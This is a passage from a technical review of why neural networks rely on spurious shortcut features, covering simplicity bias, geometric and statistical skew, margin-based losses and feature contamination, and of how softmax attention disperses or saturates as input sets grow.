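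The networks could learn the slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100 per cent accuracy with the slab features alone.

A version with images gave the same result. Each image showed either a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when given only the photographs.

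In these datasets the features agreed on every training example (nearly every one, for the photographs), so using more than one did little to reduce the loss. Shah and colleagues therefore tried a linear feature that was uninformative for a tenth of the examples, and so at most 95 per cent accurate, alongside 7-slab features that were always right. Networks with one or two hidden layers still relied on the linear feature alone and reached about 94 to 95 per cent accuracy on new examples. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes and two other training settings did not help. Training accuracy was between 98 and 99.9 per cent, so the networks had also fitted most of the training examples for which the linear feature was uninformative, but in a way that did not generalise.

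Two common methods for making networks more robust did not solve the problem either. Combining the predictions of several independently trained networks and training on inputs altered to cause mistakes (adversarial training) both produced models that still ignored every slab feature.

The experiments are from 2020 and mostly use artificial data, and Shah and colleagues conjecture that their findings apply more widely. They also prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer learns a linear feature and almost ignores a 3-slab one. The proof covers only a small number of large training steps, so a network might still learn the complex feature later.

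### How a linear cue gets ahead of XOR

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows the competition between two features through a longer stretch of training. Each input is a list of d numbers, all either 1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, y = −x₁x₂, which is 1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal.

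The third number, x₃, is a spurious cue. It equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples (the majority group) and has the opposite sign in the remaining fraction λ (the minority group). The other d − 3 numbers are random noise.

The network has one hidden layer of p ReLU units:

f(x) = (1/p) Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ · x),

and its prediction is the sign of f(x). LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples. Every step uses a fresh batch, so memorising a fixed training set plays no part in the result.

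The cue, x₃, has an advantage from the beginning because it is correlated with the label on its own. The average of x₃y is 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 when λ is 0.1. For a hidden unit with output weight a, the early gradient therefore pushes the weight on x₃ by an amount roughly proportional to a(½ − λ), even if that weight is zero. Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone is correlated with the label, because only their product matters. The push towards the XOR rule is much weaker because it depends on how far the unit already responds to the right combination of x₁ and x₂, which it hardly does at random starting weights.

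Training then goes through three phases.

First, the signs of the weights align. A unit helps predict the label from the cue if its weight on x₃ has the same sign as its output weight a. If both are positive, for example, the unit tends to switch on when x₃ is 1, which raises the output. About half the units start with mismatched signs, but their weights on x₃ are small and soon cross zero. Alignment takes on the order of √(log d / d) / η steps, where η is the learning rate.

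The weight on the cue then grows exponentially. If w is the size of that weight and θ the size of the starting weights, each step adds roughly

η (w + θ).

The XOR part of the weights can also grow by a constant factor per step, but at this stage it is far behind, only because the fixed addition that starts its growth is smaller by a factor of about √d. After about (log log d) / η steps, the network's prediction equals x₃ on almost every input.

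In the third phase, which takes up most of the training, the cue starts to suppress the XOR rule. The reason lies in the margin, y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with the network's confidence. Because the network now depends on the cue, majority examples have margins near some value γ and minority examples have margins near −γ. Under the logistic loss, an example's influence on the gradient is proportional to

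ψ(−margin), where ψ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ).

An example's weight in the gradient is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but only 0.018 at a margin of 4. Majority examples also follow the XOR rule, and the network could learn it from them, but by now they have almost no influence. Each minority example has a lot of influence, but there are very few of them.

Majority examples strengthen the cue with total force (1 − λ)ψ(−γ), and minority examples weaken it with total force λψ(γ). The difference is 1 − λ − ψ(γ), so the cue keeps growing until γ reaches log((1 − λ)/λ). This limit is higher when the minority is rarer, rising from about 2.2 for λ = 0.1 to about 4.6 for λ = 0.01.

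### What the theorem proves

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that after on the order of log(d)/η steps, or slightly fewer, the network's accuracy is at least 1 − d⁻ᶜ on the majority group and at most d⁻ᶜ on the minority group, where c is a constant. This holds with probability at least 1 − d⁻ᶜ. As the number of inputs d grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0. An earlier result shows that the same kind of network learns XOR in about this many steps without the cue, so the cue prevents the network from learning XOR in that time.

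The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority share has to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. This condition comes from the third phase, where the proof requires the cue to keep growing until γ is about log log d. At that point a majority example's influence has fallen to about 1/log d. If λ were larger than 1/log d, the minority examples would start to outweigh the majority before γ got that high. The proof also assumes large batches and small starting weights, and it describes the network after a particular number of steps, not after unlimited training.

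If λ stays constant, the cue eventually overshoots the balance point and its weight begins to shrink. This weakens the suppression and may allow the network to learn XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar do not fully prove this, but they simulated networks with 100 inputs and ten hidden units. With λ = 0.1, the XOR part stayed suppressed in the run they show. With a large enough λ, several units began to learn XOR around step 500. In simulations with 50 hidden units and a large λ, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly.

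They also analyse a simplified model of a single unit. Once the cue has reached its balance point, the XOR weight in this model grows exponentially at the rate

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ).

The rate is about 0.40 for a minority share of 10 per cent and 0.09 for a share of 1 per cent. XOR overtakes the cue at any constant share, but it takes more than four times as long at 1 per cent as at 10 per cent. The model ignores interactions between units, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the exact times.

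These results make the extreme outcome in the 2020 experiments look less inevitable. A network may learn the shortcut first and the core feature later if it trains long enough and sees enough examples where the two predict different labels.

### How strong and how common the cue has to be

In the XOR problem, the spurious cue has a very large advantage over the core feature. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for cases where the two features are more evenly matched. Like Xu and colleagues, they work in the NTK regime. They assume that separate parts of the network process the core and spurious features, and that each feature has a fixed strength in the kernel (β_c for core, β_s for spurious).

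At the start of training, the network's average output is zero, so every example pushes the output towards its own label with the same average force, one half. Since the core feature always agrees with the label, all of these pushes reinforce it, and its contribution grows at the rate β_c/2. For the spurious feature, the pushes partly cancel. A share α of the examples, the majority, reinforces it, and a share 1 − α works against it. The net effect is 2α − 1, so the spurious contribution grows at the rate β_s(2α − 1)/2. The spurious feature is therefore ahead early in training if

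β_s (2α − 1) > β_c.

Suppose the spurious feature has strength 2, the core feature has strength 1, and a fraction α of the examples is in the majority group. The spurious feature grows faster when 2 × (2α − 1) is greater than 1. If 95 per cent of the examples are in the majority group, the product is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so the spurious feature grows faster. At 75 per cent, it is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the two features grow equally fast. Below 75 per cent, the core feature grows faster. Since 2α − 1 is never more than 1, a spurious feature that is no stronger than the core feature can't grow faster than it.

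When the condition holds, the network at first gets worse on the minority group. With strengths 2 and 1 and a majority share of 95 per cent, the average margin initially rises at a rate of 1.4 for majority examples and falls at 0.4 for minority examples. Fazla and Hashemi also consider strengths that vary between examples. The network may then improve from the start on a minority photograph with a faint background and a clearly visible animal, while getting worse on others in that group.

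The condition describes only the start of training, so it doesn't settle which feature the finished network uses. It also depends on kernel strengths, which are hard to measure in a real network. Fazla and Hashemi report that a linear model trained on synthetic data changed its behaviour where the condition predicts, but they used each input's scale in the formula instead of its kernel strength. This is not a direct test, because the kernel strength in a linear model is the square of the scale.

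Some evidence also comes from a realistic network. Fazla and Hashemi trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, which combines images of land and water birds with land and water backgrounds. During training they showed the network whole images of land birds on land, then only the birds, and then only the backgrounds. Its output for the backgrounds alone settled much sooner than its output for the birds alone.

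### How much data it takes to abandon a shortcut

The results so far concern the order in which a network learns features. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, instead predict which feature a trained network will use, given the amount of training data. They treat learning as a problem of compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of N examples, when they already have the inputs. You could send a predictive model first and then only the corrections it needs. Up to a constant that is the same for every model, the expected length of the message is

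L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model p, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label compared with the best possible predictions. The theory says that training finds the model with the shortest total message.

A shortcut is cheap to describe but needs more corrections. The core feature costs more to describe but needs fewer. With little data the shortcut gives the shorter message, and the core feature takes over when N exceeds

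(L_core − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_core).

Marty and colleagues estimate the feature's description length from how quickly a network learns that feature alone, adding up the network's excess loss on new examples until it converges. For example, if a network guesses between two equally common labels for its first 10,000 examples and then predicts perfectly, the estimate is 10,000 bits.

Suppose the core feature takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut and determines the label exactly. If the shortcut is wrong for 10 per cent of the examples, it needs about 0.47 extra bits per label, so the switch to the core feature comes at about 21,000 examples. If it is wrong for only 1 per cent, it needs about 0.08 extra bits per label, and the switch comes at about 124,000. If it is never wrong in training, it needs no extra bits, and no amount of data produces a switch. This is the case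 when camels appear only in deserts, and in the datasets where all the features agreed.

The theory could also explain why the networks of Shah and colleagues kept using a linear feature that was only 95 per cent accurate. That feature gave no information about a tenth of the labels, so encoding the labels with it takes about 0.1 bits per example. If learning the slabs takes 10,000 bits, a network would need about 100,000 examples before it switched to them, even though a little over 10,000 would be enough if no simpler feature were available. These numbers are only illustrative, and Marty and colleagues did not test that dataset.

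They tested the theory by training networks from scratch to decide whether a coloured handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape was the core feature and its colour was a spurious cue. They varied the size of the training dataset and measured reliance on a feature by how much accuracy fell when they shuffled that feature across the test images. As predicted, the networks used colour when data were scarce and shape when data were plentiful, and the switch to shape took less data when colour was a less reliable guide to the label.

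### When simplicity bias protects against a spurious cue

More data can also make a network less robust. Training data often come from several sources, or environments, such as different hospitals, and an input may contain traces of its source that help predict the label. A model that uses these traces can be more accurate on the training distribution than one that uses only the core feature, but it may fail on data from a new source. If the traces are complicated, simplicity bias keeps the network from using them until it has enough data for the better predictions to outweigh the added complexity.

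Marty and colleagues added a small watermark to the edge of each digit image. Each environment had its own set of random watermark patterns, so the network had to memorise the patterns to use them. The networks relied most on the digit's shape when trained on an intermediate amount of data. With more data, they shifted to the watermarks, which predicted the training labels better. This shift required more data when the sets of patterns were larger.

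A network may therefore rely on a simple shortcut when it has too little data, the core feature when it has more, and a complex shortcut when it has too much. The middle range need not exist in every problem. If the core feature is harder to learn than every spurious cue and predicts the training labels less well, then according to the theory, no amount of data would make the network rely on it.

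Across all variations in both experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This strongly supports the theory on one artificial task, where the experimenters knew the features in advance and could measure each one separately. In photographs or text, the relevant features are harder to identify and may be harder to separate.

The theory also predicts an abrupt switch, because each of its candidate models uses only one kind of feature. The trained networks changed gradually, using both the old and new features near the switching point.

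## Why irrelevant features stay in use after the right one is available

Simplicity bias explains why a network might prefer a simple spurious feature to a complicated core one. It doesn't explain why linear classifiers, for which both features are equally simple, also rely on spurious features, even when only the core feature predicts every training label. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies why this happens.

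The simplest case has two inputs. The core feature x_c equals the label y, which is 1 or −1. The cue x_s equals y in a fraction p of the examples (the majority) and −y in the rest (the minority). A linear classifier computes

f = w_c x_c + w_s x_s

and predicts the sign of f. As before, the margin of an example is y·f. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, where "smallest" refers to the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It matters here because gradient descent with the logistic loss eventually approaches it, up to a scale factor, whenever a linear classifier can separate the classes.

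On this dataset the maximum-margin classifier has w_c = 1 and w_s = 0, however large the majority group is. Any weight on the cue would reduce one group's margin, and w_c would have to grow to compensate. So the correlation alone doesn't explain why classifiers use the cue.

### Geometric skew

In real data, some examples are harder to classify by the core feature than others. Suppose the core feature is still always right but varies in strength, so that x_c is y times a positive number. Suppose also that the weakest majority example has strength 0.1 and the weakest minority example has strength 1. It is plausible that the minority's weakest example is stronger, because a small group is less likely to contain a very hard example.

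A classifier that uses only the core feature needs w_c = 10 to give the weakest majority example a margin of 1. If it also uses the cue, w_c = 1.82 and w_s = 0.82 give both groups margins of at least 1, and the weight norm falls from 10 to about 2. The maximum-margin classifier therefore uses the cue. If a new example has a core feature of strength 0.1 and a reversed cue, its margin is 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64, so the classifier gets it wrong. It also misclassifies every other example with a reversed cue and a core feature strength below 0.45.

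Nagarajan and colleagues call this geometric skew. Let r be the norm needed to fit the minority using only core features, divided by the norm needed to fit all the training data that way. For a cue with values 1 and −1, they prove that, leaving out small correction terms,

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.01, the weight on the cue is at least 0.8, and reversing the cue turns a margin of 1 into −0.6 or less. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most about 0.11. The theorem assumes that the cue is independent of the core features within each class and that the core features have the same distribution in training and testing.

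r can be small only if fitting a larger dataset takes larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues found that it does for linear classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They don't prove why, but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, hard examples.

Nagarajan and colleagues also trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 images with coloured lines drawn through them. Each of the ten classes had its own combination of colours, which appeared on half of its training images. The other half had other classes' combinations. Mean accuracy was 84.6 per cent on the training distribution and 72.5 per cent on a test distribution without the correlation. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but the ResNet's weights also moved further from their starting values when it was trained on more images.

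### Statistical skew

Even without geometric skew, gradient descent can rely on the cue for a very long time. In the original two-input dataset, where the core feature always has strength 1, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the training process exactly for the exponential loss, exp(−margin). Starting from zero weights and taking infinitesimally small steps, the weights at time t satisfy

w_c + w_s = ln(1 + 2pt)

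w_c − w_s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The weight on the cue, w_s, rises towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) and never falls. The cue's relative influence shrinks only because the weight on the right feature, w_c, keeps growing. That growth is logarithmic in training time t, so halving the ratio w_s/w_c requires roughly squaring t. With p = 0.9, the ratio is 0.26 at t = 100, 0.13 at t = 10,000 and 0.06 at t = 100 million.

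As in Fazla and Hashemi's analysis, the majority examples outweigh the minority examples at the start of training, so the model puts weight on the cue. The gradients shrink as the margins grow, so later updates do little to correct this.

Nagarajan and colleagues extend this to larger sets of core features. If the dataset has no geometric skew, the cue's contribution to the output, divided by that of the core features, is at most a constant times

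ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln t

and at least a constant times

ln[(c + p) / (c + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t,

where c and the other constants depend on the dataset. Both bounds are zero when p is one half, and both increase with p.

A small remaining weight on the cue need not cause mistakes. In the two-input example at t = 10,000, a reversed cue changes the prediction only if it is about eight times as strong as in training.

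To separate the two skews in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made a balanced dataset in which each image appeared with every version of the cue. They then duplicated the majority examples until these outnumbered the minority ten to one. Duplicates leave the maximum-margin classifier unchanged, so this adds statistical skew but no geometric skew. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained with the duplicates were more vulnerable to changes in the cue.

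### The preference for large margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, also attribute the problem to the maximum-margin solution. (Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, and with two classes it is the logistic loss.) They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input was the core feature, which equalled the label. Another was a shortcut, ten times as large, that agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time. The other 298 were random noise.

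The classifier fitted every training example, but its test accuracy was below 40 per cent even after 50,000 passes through the training data. The shortcut agreed with the label in only 10 per cent of the test examples. The classifier was right on about 90 per cent of new majority examples and about 30 per cent of new minority ones.

To reach a margin of 1, the classifier needs a weight of 1 on the core feature but only 0.1 on the shortcut, because the shortcut is ten times as large. If it relies on the shortcut, it misclassifies the minority examples unless it memorises them from their noise. It can memorise one by adding that example's noise values, multiplied by its label, to the weights on the noise inputs. With about 300 noise inputs, this raises the example's own margin by about 300 but typically changes another example's margin by only about 17, the square root of 300. The classifier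 can therefore add a small multiple of these values to correct the minority without changing the majority's margins much.

Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the minority is small enough, there are enough noise inputs and the shortcut is large enough. The classifier then gets at most 50 per cent of new minority examples right. This can happen even with more training examples than weights, but in that case the theorem requires the minority's share to shrink slowly as the dataset grows.

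The argument overlaps with geometric skew. If we count the noise inputs among the core features, the minority is easier to fit than the whole dataset because it has fewer examples to memorise. Puli and colleagues treat noise separately, which lets them show when reliance on the cue is strong enough to reduce minority accuracy to chance or below.

If this linear problem has more training examples than input dimensions, a classifier that gives every example the same margin must rely on the core feature alone, because using the shortcut would raise some margins and lower others. Puli and colleagues therefore tried four loss functions that discourage very large margins. One follows the logistic loss until the margin reaches a threshold and then rises, while another adds a penalty on the squared output.

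They tested these losses on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and gender is the shortcut. In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut. The table gives the range of accuracy on the worst-performing group across the four losses, in per cent, with settings chosen either with or without group labels in the validation data.

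| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, with group labels | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| Margin losses, with group labels | 79.4–82.8 | 75.9–80.5 | 67.8–69.9 |
| Cross-entropy, without group labels | 57.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| Margin losses, without group labels | 70.3–76.7 | 74.5–78.7 | 65.6–67.8 |

All four losses beat cross-entropy on every dataset. But each average comes from only two seeds, and the standard deviation for cross-entropy on CelebA with group labels was 9.4 points. Changing the learning rate and the penalty on large weights also changed cross-entropy's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate and a large penalty keep the margins from growing, and so have part of the same effect as their losses.

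### Larger models and the minority group

A model with more capacity can memorise more exceptions. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that enlarging a model well beyond the size needed to fit all its training data can raise its error on minority groups while lowering its average error. In simulations and on two image datasets, the effect depended on the relative sizes of the majority and minority groups and on how strong the spurious signal was relative to its noise.

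Sagawa and colleagues' explanation is that large models favour solutions that require memorising fewer examples. Suppose the cue predicts the label correctly for 950 of 1,000 training examples, the majority, and the core feature is wrong for 10 per cent of examples. A model that uses the core feature has to memorise 100 exceptions, but one that uses the cue has to memorise only the 50 minority examples. Giving the minority more weight in the loss doesn't change these numbers. If all but 50 of the majority examples are discarded, the core feature leaves about 10 exceptions, while the cue still leaves 50. They found that discarding majority examples gave large models a low minority error, but upweighting the minority did not.

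Large models can make reliance on spurious features worse, but later theory shows that using a smaller one doesn't guarantee that the problem goes away. Puli and colleagues point out that in the linear setting of Sagawa and colleagues, the spurious cue adds information that the core feature lacks, so even the best predictor for the training distribution would use it. In their own example, reliance on the cue requires neither this extra information nor more weights than training examples. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss on the training distribution. Some reliance can therefore improve in-distribution performance, so choosing a model by its held-out loss may favour one that relies on the spurious feature.

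### Features unrelated to the label

Networks can also come to depend on features that are uncorrelated with the label. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Each input is a sum of core features and background features. The sign of the core features matches the label, so they alone are enough to predict every label. The background features have positive strengths that are independent of the label.

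When a hidden unit with a positive output weight is on, a training example with label 1 moves the unit's input weights towards the example, and one with label −1 moves them away. When the unit is off, examples don't change these weights. At the start of training, the unit is on about equally often for both classes, so the two classes' effects on the weight of a background feature cancel. As the unit learns the core features, it switches on for almost all examples of one class and almost none of the other, so the effects no longer cancel.

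Suppose a background feature has an average strength of 0.5, and the unit is on for 90 per cent of one class and 10 per cent of the other. The net push on that feature is then roughly proportional to (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.4. If the unit responded equally to both classes, the push would be zero.

Zhang and colleagues call the result feature contamination. After enough training, many hidden units carry substantial weight on both core and background features, despite a penalty on large weights. The loss is close to zero on the training distribution but stays high when the background features turn negative. Negative values reduce the units' inputs and can switch units off, which also removes the core features' contribution to the output. Units in a linear network don't switch off, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the network's background weights stay negligible.

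The background, unlike a spurious cue, carries no information about the training labels, so balancing it across the classes would not help. However, the theorem assumes a severe shift, in which many background features move together to values that never occurred in training.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the effect in deep networks. They started with models such as CLIP, which are trained on large, varied image collections and perform well under many distribution shifts. For each model, they trained a new network of the same architecture to reproduce its internal representations, using only images from a narrower distribution. Across six models and eight datasets, the copies did about as well as the originals on that distribution. On shifted versions of ImageNet, the copies closed only about half the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and the originals, and they did worse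 still on two other datasets.

The gap is compatible with feature contamination but does not single it out. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the gap, because the copies and the originals should share them, but the copies matched the originals only on the training distribution, and many functions agree there and differ elsewhere. The networks' units provide more specific evidence, as they became selective for a few classes during training and were less selective on shifted images. When Zhang and colleagues added red borders unrelated to the labels to CIFAR-10 images, the features a ResNet learned also changed colour.

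### Where spurious features sit in a network

If some units carried only spurious features, one could remove them. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), the units of small networks trained on artificial logical tasks separated into core and spurious groups, and the same split appeared across the layers of a four-layer MLP.

Relevant and irrelevant features are harder to separate in larger image models. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) ranks the units in a network's final representation by how much they respond to the background. With a ResNet-50, a linear classifier that used only the 50 units that responded least to the background had a higher worst-group accuracy than one that used all the units. With DINOv2, a vision Transformer, selecting units this way made the results worse, and no unit was clearly spurious.

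*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) compares convolutional networks with vision Transformers using a score for how much each unit depends on spurious features. It finds that the networks only partly separate these features from the others, and that the degree of separation varies with the architecture. It concludes that existing remedies for shortcut learning rest on incomplete assumptions. This matters for methods that retrain only the last layer, because they can give a spurious unit zero weight but cannot easily remove the spurious part of a unit that also encodes other features.

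### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different responses to changes in training. Longer training should slowly reduce the effect of statistical skew, and Nagarajan and colleagues note that a penalty on large weights speeds this up. Neither change removes geometric skew, because even the maximum-margin classifier uses the cue. Balancing the dataset so that both groups contain the same core examples removes both skews, but feature contamination can still occur. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on such a dataset were still not completely robust to changes in the coloured lines, and Nagarajan and colleagues suspected a further cause specific to neural networks.

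Geometric skew and feature contamination are competing explanations for failures involving a feature that looks unrelated to the label. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet on pictures of cats and dogs, nearly all tinted blue and about 20 tinted green, with the tint independent of the animal. Accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points when every test picture was green. They attribute the drop to a hidden correlation. The difference between the blue and green channels is a copy of the picture at nearly full strength. The network can read the label from this copy, but the copy's sign reverses when the tint changes. Feature contamination would also predict lower accuracy when the tint changes, without needing such a copy.

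Another of their experiments supports the hidden-correlation explanation. They added a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image, and brightening the line at test time lowered accuracy by at least 27 points. When they erased the rest of the picture from that channel before training, brightening the line had no effect, although the line was just as unrelated to the label as before. However, a single line may be too small a change to cause the failure Zhang and colleagues describe, in which many background features shift at once. Training a linear classifier on the tinted pictures would be a more direct test, because linear models can have geometric skew but not feature contamination.

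## How attention and normalisation fail on new magnitudes and larger sets

The MLPs inside a Transformer can extrapolate wrongly, just as a network made only of MLPs can. Attention and normalisation add other failures. When an input contains many more items than the training inputs did, attention can spread its weights too thinly to pick out the item that matters. Attention can also put almost all its weight on one number if that number is unusually large. Normalisation just before the output puts a fixed limit on the size of a prediction.

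### Why attention weights shrink in larger sets

An attention head gives each item a score, which is the inner product of a query vector (from the token that the head is updating) and a key vector (from the item). Softmax, which also turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, converts the scores e₁ to eₙ into weights:

αₖ = exp(eₖ/θ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ/θ).

The temperature θ is normally 1, and lowering it makes differences between scores affect the attention weights more. The head then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the items' values.

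Suppose one item scores 5 above all the others. At a temperature of 1, its weight is e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1), which is about 0.91 among 16 items, 0.13 among 1,000 and 0.015 among 10,000. Each of the other items adds little to the denominator, but in a large set together they outweigh the top item. To keep the top item's weight at 0.9, the gap has to be ln(n − 1) + ln 9, which grows with the logarithm of n. The gap is 4.9 for 16 items, 9.1 for 1,000 and 11.4 for 10,000.

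Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call this effect dispersion. They prove that if all the scores lie between two constants m and M, however many items there are, then every weight satisfies

(1/n) · exp(−(M − m)/θ) ≤ αₖ ≤ (1/n) · exp((M − m)/θ).

For the upper bound, the numerator of αₖ is at most exp(M/θ), and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least exp(m/θ). Swapping m and M gives the lower bound. Every weight, including the largest, therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

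The attention scores in a Transformer with a finite vocabulary are always bounded. Finitely many token vectors fit inside a closed, bounded region, and an MLP maps any such region to another because it is continuous. Attention averages the values, so its output stays within the smallest convex region that contains them. These bounds don't depend on the number of items, so as the input grows, dispersion must eventually affect every head that attends to all of it. The theorem doesn't directly cover positional encodings that take new values at new positions.

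How soon attention disperses depends on the spread M − m. Veličković and colleagues measured this spread in Gemma 2B and 7B, small open language models from 2024, on a piece of code about 4,000 tokens long. The average across heads was 5.7 in one model and 5.8 in the other. At a spread of 5.7, no token in an input of that length can receive more than about 7 per cent of the weight. But the widest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.8, which allows one token to receive most of the weight until the input reaches millions of tokens. Some heads could therefore stay sharp at any length that people actually use, even though the theorem makes dispersion inevitable in the limit.

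Dispersion leads to wrong answers when the output depends on a single item. For example, a network might have to find the largest item in a set with one item a and n − 1 copies of a smaller item b. As the weight on a shrinks, the head's output approaches its output for copies of b alone. Once the difference is smaller than the numerical precision, the network has to give the same answer with or without a.

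### Finding the largest item

To test this, Veličković and colleagues trained a network with a single attention head to predict the class of the highest-priority item in a set. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes. The training sets had 5 to 16 items, and the test sets had up to 16,384. Priorities came from the same range in both, so only the number of items was new.

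They also tried a remedy called adaptive temperature, which lowers the temperature when the attention weights are spread too evenly. They fitted a curve that gives the temperature from the entropy of the weights and applied it to the trained networks without changing anything else. The table gives mean percentage accuracy over ten seeds. Guessing would give 10 per cent.

| Items in the set | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
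|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| 128 | 89.7 | 89.9 |
| 1,024 | 53.8 | 57.7 |
| 4,096 | 22.6 | 24.9 |
| 16,384 | 12.4 | 14.0 |

Adaptive temperature helped a little on large sets, but accuracy still fell almost to chance. It helped more when the model was also trained with it. When Veličković and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B on thirty textbook algorithms written out as text, using adaptive temperature in both training and testing improved accuracy on nearly all of them. They describe the method as ad hoc and stress that their theorem still applies.

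Some kinds of attention avoid this problem. Linear and sigmoid attention don't force the weights to sum to one, so extra items don't automatically reduce the weight on the right one, although ranking items becomes harder. Attention limited to a fixed number of nearby items also avoids it, as does hard attention, which selects only the highest-scoring item. Hard attention is the limit of softmax as the temperature approaches zero, but large Transformers tend to train poorly with it.

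### Errors that a lower temperature cannot fix

Zero temperature removes dispersion, but the answer is right only if the correct item has the highest score. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) separates dispersion from two other failures, resolution and carried error, by using a different task for each.

The dispersion task comes from the card game SET, where three cards form a set if each attribute, such as colour or shape, is either the same on all three or different on all three. An attention layer had to decide whether two cards on the table completed a set with a card in hand. Mohsenvand chose the layer's weights by hand, which ruled out learning errors as a cause of failure. The layer began to fail at 48 cards with the best temperature for 8 cards, and at 256 cards with the best temperature for 32. When the temperature fell with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs,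 the layer was right on every deal up to 364 cards, the largest size tested.

Layers with learned weights showed the same pattern. Six layers trained on 8 cards averaged 72.0 per cent at 364 cards, and three of them were at chance. At zero temperature, the same weights reached 99.8 per cent.

Zero temperature helped much less with finding the largest item. Veličković and colleagues had expected it to reduce accuracy there, because the wrong item can get the highest score in large sets. When Mohsenvand retrained their network and tested it on 4,096 items, zero temperature raised accuracy from 17.6 to 36.3 per cent.

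The remaining errors came from small inaccuracies in the learned scores. Within each class, an item's score rose with its priority, but each class also had its own offset, equivalent to a few thousandths of the priority range. Among n random priorities between 0 and 1, the top two differ by 1/(n + 1) on average. That gap is about 0.059 for 16 items, so an offset of 0.004 rarely matters in training. For 4,096 items it is about 0.00024, so the offset often decides which item wins. Mohsenvand calls this a failure of resolution. No temperature can fix it, because temperature doesn't affect the order of the scores.

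From the offsets alone, Mohsenvand predicted each network's zero-temperature accuracy on 4,096 items to within half a percentage point. This is strong evidence for the explanation in these networks. But the retrained networks did up to 18.5 points worse than the published ones, so the originals may have had smaller offsets.

Another network in the same study compared pairs of priorities directly instead of learning a score for each item. When it counted the comparisons softly, its accuracy at 4,096 items was 42 per cent. The same weights at zero temperature were right on at least 99.96 per cent of sets, so dispersion caused almost all of the errors. A version trained with hard comparisons from the start was right on at least 99.95 per cent of sets at every size up to 16,384, for all ten seeds. This design needs a separate state for every pair of items, and its computation grows with the cube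 of the number of items.

Networks that apply the same layer repeatedly, passing a list of real numbers from one repetition to the next, also pass along any error in those numbers. Mohsenvand trained such a network to reproduce depth-first search, which explores a graph by following each path as far as it goes before turning back. At the depths seen in training, the right answer scored about 15 higher than the best wrong one. Deeper in the search, the difference fell to between −0.6 and 4.4, and a negative difference means a wrong answer. A network that rebuilt its state at every repetition from the input and a set of bits made no mistakes on the test graphs, but it also handled positions differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rebuilding the state.

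### When one large number takes all the attention

Attention can also fail because the scores are too far apart. If the top item scores at least δ above every other item, its weight at a temperature of 1 is at least

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−δ)).

With 40 items, if the highest attention score exceeds the next highest by 4, the top item gets a weight of at least 0.58. If the gap is 10, the weight is at least 0.998, and the output depends almost entirely on that item. This saturation is harmful when the task requires information from many items.

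Large inputs can cause saturation because many experiments represent a number x as the vector xW, where W is a learned list of weights. Without normalisation or positional encodings, the score between two numbers is proportional to their product, so multiplying the query by ten makes every gap between scores ten times larger. Layer normalisation limits this growth by capping the length of the vectors that enter the attention layer.

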